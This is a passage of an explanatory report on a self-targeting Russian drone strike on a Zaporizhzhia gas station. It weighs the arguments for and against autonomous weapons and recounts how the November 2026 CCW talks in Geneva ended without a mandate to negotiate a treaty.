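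### How often do such weapons make mistakes?

No published figures show how often self-targeting drones in Ukraine attack the wrong target. Bondar's estimate of success rates with autonomous navigation measures how often drones complete their missions, not how often they identify targets correctly. A drone can accurately hit a civilian bus that it has mistaken for a military target.

The reported Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar doesn't help much either, because the hits Alexander Kokhanovskyy described account for perhaps three of the ten drones, and he gave no figures for what the others hit.

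Older cases show that both people and machines make fatal mistakes. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul watched a car for hours and mistook its driver for a terrorist. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Having a person make the final decision doesn't help much if that person simply trusts the machine. In 2003, American Patriot air defense batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. The software mistook the British jet for an enemy missile, and the crew fired because they had little time to decide.

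These cases can't show whether pilots or software are safer. A fair test would show both the same scenes of civilians and soldiers and count the wrong attacks by each. Armies may have run such tests in secret. A detector's score on clear pictures of tanks would be a poor substitute, because false detections are more common where most objects are civilian.

Even a lower error rate would not necessarily mean fewer deaths, and much of the disagreement is about what the weapons would replace. Suppose a self-targeting drone that gets through is half as likely as a piloted one to kill a bystander, but three times as many get through because jamming no longer stops them. Bystander deaths would rise by half, since 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If an army instead used self-targeting drones to replace artillery fire on the same targets, deaths could fall.

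### What the strike means for both sides

The Zaporizhzhia strike does little to support the case for such weapons. Defenders argue that a weapon that identifies its target before striking can avoid civilians, but this one was apparently searching for a civilian object. With a perfect detector and no wall in the way, the drone would have hit a propane tank at a working gas station, which might have killed more people than the collision did.

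The comparison with artillery also doesn't fit this attack very well, because the self-targeting drone may have replaced a piloted Molniya. If jamming had stopped a piloted drone, the people at the gas station would have been safer still. Defenders of such weapons have a better comparison in the rocket attack the day before, which killed people at a gas station in Izium without using AI.

Defenders of such weapons could fairly object that this drone was not the kind they defend. There is no public evidence that its Russian designers programmed it to turn away from people, and an army that sends drones to civilian gas stations has little reason to add such a safeguard. A safer weapon is possible in principle, but whether it protects anyone depends on the people who train and launch it.

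The strike is not a very good example for opponents of such weapons either. Nothing published suggests that the software mistook a civilian for a soldier. It may not have been looking for people at all, in which case it would not have registered Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. The drone killed them after hitting a wall, and a piloted one might have done the same. Unless a detection error sent this drone into the building, the collision is little evidence of the dangers of letting software choose targets.

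The opponents' point about human control holds up better. Bubynets was running when the drone came down, and nobody could see her through its camera or turn it away. A pilot would have had the chance to spare her, but the drone's designers had removed that chance. A pilot might not have spared her either, since Russian pilots have deliberately hunted civilians along the Dnipro River.

### Ukraine as victim and developer

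Ukraine is in an awkward position because it is developing the same kind of weapon. Mykhailo Fedorov told the Times that Ukraine had tested a self-targeting drone in occupied Crimea, and Türk mentioned Ukrainian tests in the same speech in which he condemned the Russian killings. Minaiev's complaint that machines are deciding to strike also applies to those tests.

Drones have gradually come to need less human control, as Ukraine's best-known drone attack shows. On June 1, 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, 117 Ukrainian drones attacked bases for Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. People chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could finish its attack even if it lost contact with its operator. *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, argues that this feature deserved far more attention than it got. The feature guides a drone only on the final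 approach to its target, but that is one step fewer that needs a person than with a fully manual drone.

Ukrainian officials can avoid the contradiction if they object to the target instead of the technology. Sending a self-targeting drone to a bomber base is very different from sending one to a gas station, and Ukraine reportedly forbids autonomous attacks on people. Ukraine can also argue that it is defending itself against a larger army and can't safely give up a weapon that Russia keeps. That is a serious argument, but Russia could use Ukraine's tests to argue the same thing, and each new report of progress on one side gives the other a reason to speed up its own work. Kokhanovskyy, who wants Ukraine to loosen its rules on autonomous targeting, could cite the deaths in Zaporizhzhia as easily as Türk did.

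## Did the strike affect the Geneva treaty talks of November 2026?

Campaigners, journalists and the UN human rights chief cited the Zaporizhzhia strike in the months before the Geneva conference, but no government appears to have changed its position because of it. The conference ended before dawn on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia, whose drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy, would not agree even to the word "negotiate," and because states in the CCW decide by consensus, it could veto new rules for such drones.

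### How the CCW gives every state a veto

The CCW, which opened for signature in 1981, is mostly a framework. Its five protocols contain the rules for particular weapons: fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins the convention chooses which protocols to accept. Cuba, for example, told the other members in September 2026 that it would stay with the original protocol on mines instead of the stricter 1996 version. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a sixth protocol.

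Consensus means that a decision passes only if no state formally objects. States also need consensus to adopt the agenda and confirm the rules of procedure, so a single state can hold up a meeting before anyone has discussed a weapon. Russia did this well before the Zaporizhzhia strike. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia would confirm the rules for the 2024 annual meeting only if the others restricted the role of observers such as campaign groups, so the members met informally. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will.

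The CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report. That is right if the 2003 protocol is excluded, which covers clearing unexploded munitions and doesn't restrict any weapon.

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Panama complained that states were using consensus as a veto. Others value the consensus rule because it keeps the major military powers in the talks. The American delegate said that the CCW has "all of the key countries," and Japan's ambassador argued that rules are more effective if everyone can accept them, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. The argument has some force, since a ban accepted only by countries without such drones would not have protected anyone in Zaporizhzhia. But consensus also lets the states with the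 most to lose from new restrictions block them.

### The September report and the October vote

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the Group of Governmental Experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature," which left open whether it would be legally binding. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. By September 4, 2026, more than 70 supported using the group's work as the basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

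The experts finished their report in the early hours of September 5. India's ambassador called it an important accomplishment, because states had agreed for the first time on a working description of autonomous weapons. They had also built the text around two tiers, which in this debate means banning some of these weapons and regulating the rest. Brazil and Norway accepted the report as a basis for negotiations but said it had shortcomings.

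Some of these shortcomings arose because American and Russian representatives had removed several safeguards from the draft, including provisions on ethics and oversight, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement on AI* (2026). NV was relaying a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks.

The drafts had also lost the limit to targets that are military by nature and the reference to traceability, both of which would have mattered for the Zaporizhzhia drone. The limit on targets was already gone in July, before the public knew that the drone had no pilot. The experts began their last session a week after the Times published its investigation. That session was the first real opportunity for the strike to strengthen the text, but the experts adopted a weaker text than earlier drafts.

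In October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, up from 156 a year earlier. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's members to complete the experts' draft "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

The seven additional votes need not be an effect of the strike, because the 2026 total is within the usual range. The committee's first resolution on these weapons received 164 votes in favor in 2023, and the next received 161 in 2024. Totals vary partly with which states are present and with the exact text. The vote also had no legal force in Geneva, since the General Assembly decides by majority and can only urge the CCW to act.

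### What the main groups wanted

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a legally binding protocol and wanted states to negotiate it within a year. Britain, France and Germany also wanted negotiations but were willing to leave the legal status of the result open. The United States proposed five years of work toward a nonbinding text.

The American position predated the strike. A Pentagon spokesperson had told Reuters that the department was not convinced "that existing law is insufficient," and had said that autonomous weapons might be less dangerous to civilians than conventional ones, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*.

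Russia also held that existing law is enough. Its delegate said in September that the only answer to problems with conventional weapons was to comply with the CCW, its protocols and humanitarian law. He accused certain countries and campaigners of using humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones," to push for bans. He gave no example, and nothing in his speech shows that he was thinking of the gas station strike.

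Several large military powers had less clear positions. China said it favored new rules for emerging technologies, but also wanted a plan of work that everyone could accept. India wanted to keep the subject in the CCW and avoid competing sets of rules. Israel stressed that the experts' report did not settle what kind of agreement, if any, should follow.

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, a legal news service. "Open to" is a broad category, and the number is not directly comparable with the 163 votes in New York, because the General Assembly has 193 members and the CCW has 128. States can also vote for a resolution about future negotiations more easily than they can commit to a binding text. Still, the count leaves little doubt that most states at the conference were at least willing to negotiate.

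### Five days in Geneva

The conference opened on Monday, November 16, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers. A day earlier, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) had reported that diplomats expected this, and that the dispute would be about whether and when organizations such as the European Union could speak.

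The EU is an observer in the CCW, although its member countries are parties. Russia had already set a condition in September, when it agreed to confirm the rules of procedure for the preparatory meeting on the understanding that nongovernmental participants would not make accusations against states. Its delegate said the decision would otherwise be "null and void."

Russia's earlier objections to observers are enough to explain the dispute over restricting them. Russia said in September that it objected to statements observers had made in 2022 and 2023, and it had disrupted the 2024 meeting over the same issue. Keeping observers from talking about Zaporizhzhia would also have been convenient for Russia, but that doesn't establish a motive.

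The fullest public account of the rest of the week is by Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on disarmament diplomacy and clearly favors a treaty. In Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, he describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 won the support of a clear majority early in the week. About a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the main proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words that not everyone has accepted. The text then changed several more times:

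| Time | What the conference would ask states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with both binding and nonbinding parts |
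| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

No one seemed to know what a framework protocol would be, since the CCW is already a framework. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind. The other states could not verify that claim, and it left them little option but to weaken their own proposal. The session ended just before 5 a.m.

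Press reports differ on who was to blame. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Russia, while *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss report that lists the United States among the opponents of a specific negotiating mandate. Both accounts can be right, since Løvold reports that the two countries had weakened the text all week and that Russia objected to the final version containing the word "negotiate". It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted that version, because it never had to state its position.

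### What the conference decided

The final document gives the Group of Governmental Experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. States will decide afterward whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or something weaker. Both the text and its legal status need consensus, so Russia, the United States or any other member can block a treaty at either stage.

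The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters less than the fight over it suggests, because states have "elaborated" binding treaties at the UN before. In 2019, on Russia's own initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. Dropping the promise of a protocol and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was more serious in Geneva, because without them a text that merely repeats existing law would fulfill the mandate.

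The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward." That claim has some merit. At the previous review conference, in 2021, states asked the experts only to elaborate "possible measures." In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument itself. Jurist adds that the Swiss defended the compromise by pointing to the consensus rule, which had indeed made an immediate treaty mandate impossible by Saturday morning. But it has taken the CCW five years to move from requesting measures to requesting an instrument, and no state has accepted a new obligation in that time.

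During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that they "must act now." Afterward, it said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the decision diluted. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that armies were already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield and that delay put civilians at risk. Her reported remarks don't mention the strike.

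### Who cited the strike?

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made the clearest diplomatic use of the strike when he condemned the killings before the Human Rights Council in September. On November 13, three days before the conference, he again called for binding international rules. He had warned about such weapons before the strike, and the deaths gave him a stronger example.

Journalists and academics made the connection more directly. During the experts' last session, Asia Times republished an article from The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, that presented the strike as a sign that weapons were sliding toward full autonomy. It said the drone used AI to decide "where and when to strike," which goes too far, since people had chosen the gas station. In October, Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026) opened with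 the strike and reported that 128 countries would meet the following month to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

In other coverage, the war in Ukraine served more as general background. AsiaOne's preview of the conference, *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), is illustrated with a photograph of a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, not a Russian one. Euronews' *Countries to decide future of ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026) leads with appeals by the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo XIV.

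Twenty-eight states and the European Union spoke in the opening debate of the preparatory meeting in September, about two weeks after the Times published its investigation, and none of them named the strike. Ireland came closest when its representative mentioned "concerning reports" of the use of autonomous weapons in current conflicts, but the representative referred to Ukraine by name only when discussing incendiary weapons. The Palestinian representative complained that companies test autonomous weapons on people in the Global South, including Palestinians, and then market them as battle-tested. Ukrainian officials made a similar complaint, that Russia was using Zaporizhzhia as a test site, but the Palestinian representative didn't make the comparison.

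Governments had good diplomatic reasons for this silence. Those that wanted Russia's agreement had little to gain from accusing it in public, especially when Russia was already threatening to disrupt meetings over "politicized" statements. Ukraine also held the evidence about the drone's software, so a delegate who relied on it would have had to defend details that outsiders could not check.

### Where was Ukraine?

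Ukraine did not speak in that debate. It had more reason than any other country to raise the strike, but it was testing drones of its own, which made it an awkward advocate for a ban.

Ukraine broadly favored rules in public. In September 2025, President Zelenskyy called for global rules on AI in weapons, as reported in SBS's *Stop Russia's war or face dangerous arms race, Zelenskyy tells UN*. Two months later, Ukraine and several other countries joined the European Union in submitting a working paper to the CCW that called the convention an essential part of humanitarian law (European Union, 2025). At the November 2026 conference, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, Ukraine was among the European and NATO states, not the seven states leading the push for a binding protocol within a year.

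No public statement, working paper or report from the conference appears to show Ukraine using the deaths in Zaporizhzhia to argue for a treaty. Russia also does not seem to have replied to the allegation in any CCW meeting. A delegation may still have raised the strike, since much of the bargaining in November took place behind closed doors with no public transcript.

### Did it change anyone's position?

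No government is known to have changed its position after August 24 and given the strike as a reason, which would be the best evidence of an effect. The next best evidence would be a clear jump in support, and the available numbers don't show one. Brazil spoke for 47 states at the experts' last session, five more than had joined its statement a year before. Governments usually need weeks to agree on a joint statement, and this one came within 11 days of the Times investigation, so at least some of the additional states had probably decided to join before the investigation was published.

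Delegates had also heard before the strike that Russia was building self-targeting drones. According to KSL's report, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, had already tracked about 200 autonomous weapon systems in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. The report also says that Russian forces had deployed about 3,000 Veter attack drones, which can reportedly find and attack targets by themselves. The strike added three named victims and wreckage to what delegates knew.

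Above all, more support could not have changed the result, because the talks required consensus. Even if the strike had persuaded 20 hesitant governments to back a binding protocol, Russia could still have refused at 3:30 in the morning. Only the objecting states could have changed the outcome, and the main ones had held their positions for years. Russia and the United States had also opposed a negotiating mandate at the 2021 review conference, before anyone had heard of an AI Molniya.

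The strike could have made Russia more determined to oppose a new treaty, which might restrict a weapon its army was testing. It could also have encouraged the majority to keep bargaining through the night instead of giving up on Thursday. Both are plausible, but no one who was in the room has publicly said so, and events that would have happened without the strike can't show that it had either effect. The strike did affect the public argument around the talks by giving campaigners and reporters a recent case to use instead of hypothetical ones.

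### What would the rejected proposals have meant for this drone?

None of the proposals could have prevented the deaths of July 6, and even the fastest would have taken years to restrict a similar drone. If states had negotiated a protocol within a year, they would have finished in late 2027. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in October 1995, took effect in July 1998. At that pace, a protocol on autonomous weapons would have taken effect in about 2030.

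The treaty would then have bound only the states that accepted it. Russia could have allowed the negotiations, taken part and then declined to join, so its resistance to the word "negotiate" is somewhat surprising. One explanation is that a treaty can damage the reputation of countries outside it and put pressure on their suppliers and allies. Another is that once negotiations have begun, it is harder to stop them from continuing in another forum.

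A treaty's contents would have mattered just as much. The best-known proposal, which Sri Lanka and the Palestinian delegation supported in September, is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would probably not have covered this drone, because the drone's software was most likely looking for propane tanks.

Other proposals would have fit the case better:

| Proposed rule | Would it cover a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia? |
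|---|---|
| Ban on targeting people | Probably not, if it was looking for tanks |
| Ban on weapons outside human control | Perhaps, depending on whether choosing the station counts as control |
| Only targets that are military by nature | Yes, because propane tanks are ordinary civilian objects |
| A way to deactivate the weapon after launch | Yes, because this drone had no radio link |
| Nonbinding principles, as the United States preferred | Only if Russia chose to follow them |

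If the gas station was a civilian object, existing law already prohibited the attack. A new protocol would mainly have simplified the case. Under current law, a prosecutor has to show what the planners knew about that particular station. If Russia were bound by a rule that allows self-targeting weapons only against targets such as tanks and warships, a prosecutor would only have to show that someone had trained the software to find propane tanks and sent it to attack them. The list of categories that Ukrainian officials say they found on the computer would then itself be important evidence of a violation.

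Enforcement would still be difficult. The CCW has no inspectors, investigators would again need a readable computer, and Russia could encrypt the next one.

### Could states negotiate somewhere else?

Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules would now have to pursue them outside the CCW. By early December, no government appeared to have formally launched a separate negotiation, though governments could do so in several ways.

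The Palestinian delegation had suggested an intermediate option in September. If the conference failed to agree on a mandate, members would call a special conference under Article 8(2) of the convention. A majority of members can call one, so Russia could not prevent it from meeting. But the article requires states to adopt any new protocol the same way they adopted the convention, by consensus, so Russia might still be able to veto the protocol.

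The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales, is a close precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on its text in March 2013, and the General Assembly adopted it a few days later with 154 votes in favor. A majority for negotiations on autonomous weapons seems possible given the 163 votes of October 2026, but it is not certain, because some governments that vote for resolutions about the CCW's work may not want to negotiate outside the CCW. Spain and Italy, for example, said in September that the discussion belonged there.

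A group of governments could also negotiate a treaty among themselves. Canada began such a process for antipersonnel mines in 1996, after the CCW had agreed only on partial restrictions, and the treaty was ready for signature 14 months later. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after a CCW conference failed to agree on negotiations in 2006. Both treaties ban the weapons completely and have more than 100 members.

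Russia and the United States joined neither treaty, and the mine ban has recently lost support among the countries most threatened by Russia. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, and Ukraine, also a member, moved to free itself from its obligations. Those countries might also hesitate to give up drones that choose their own targets while Russia keeps them.

Even if Russia didn't join, a treaty could restrict the supply of parts for drones like the Molniya. The mine ban treaty forbids its members to help anyone, including non-members, do what it prohibits. A similar clause could require members to act against companies on their territory that knowingly supply computers or cameras for banned weapons. It would have less effect on the trade that probably supplied the Zaporizhzhia drone unless China and the other transit countries also joined.
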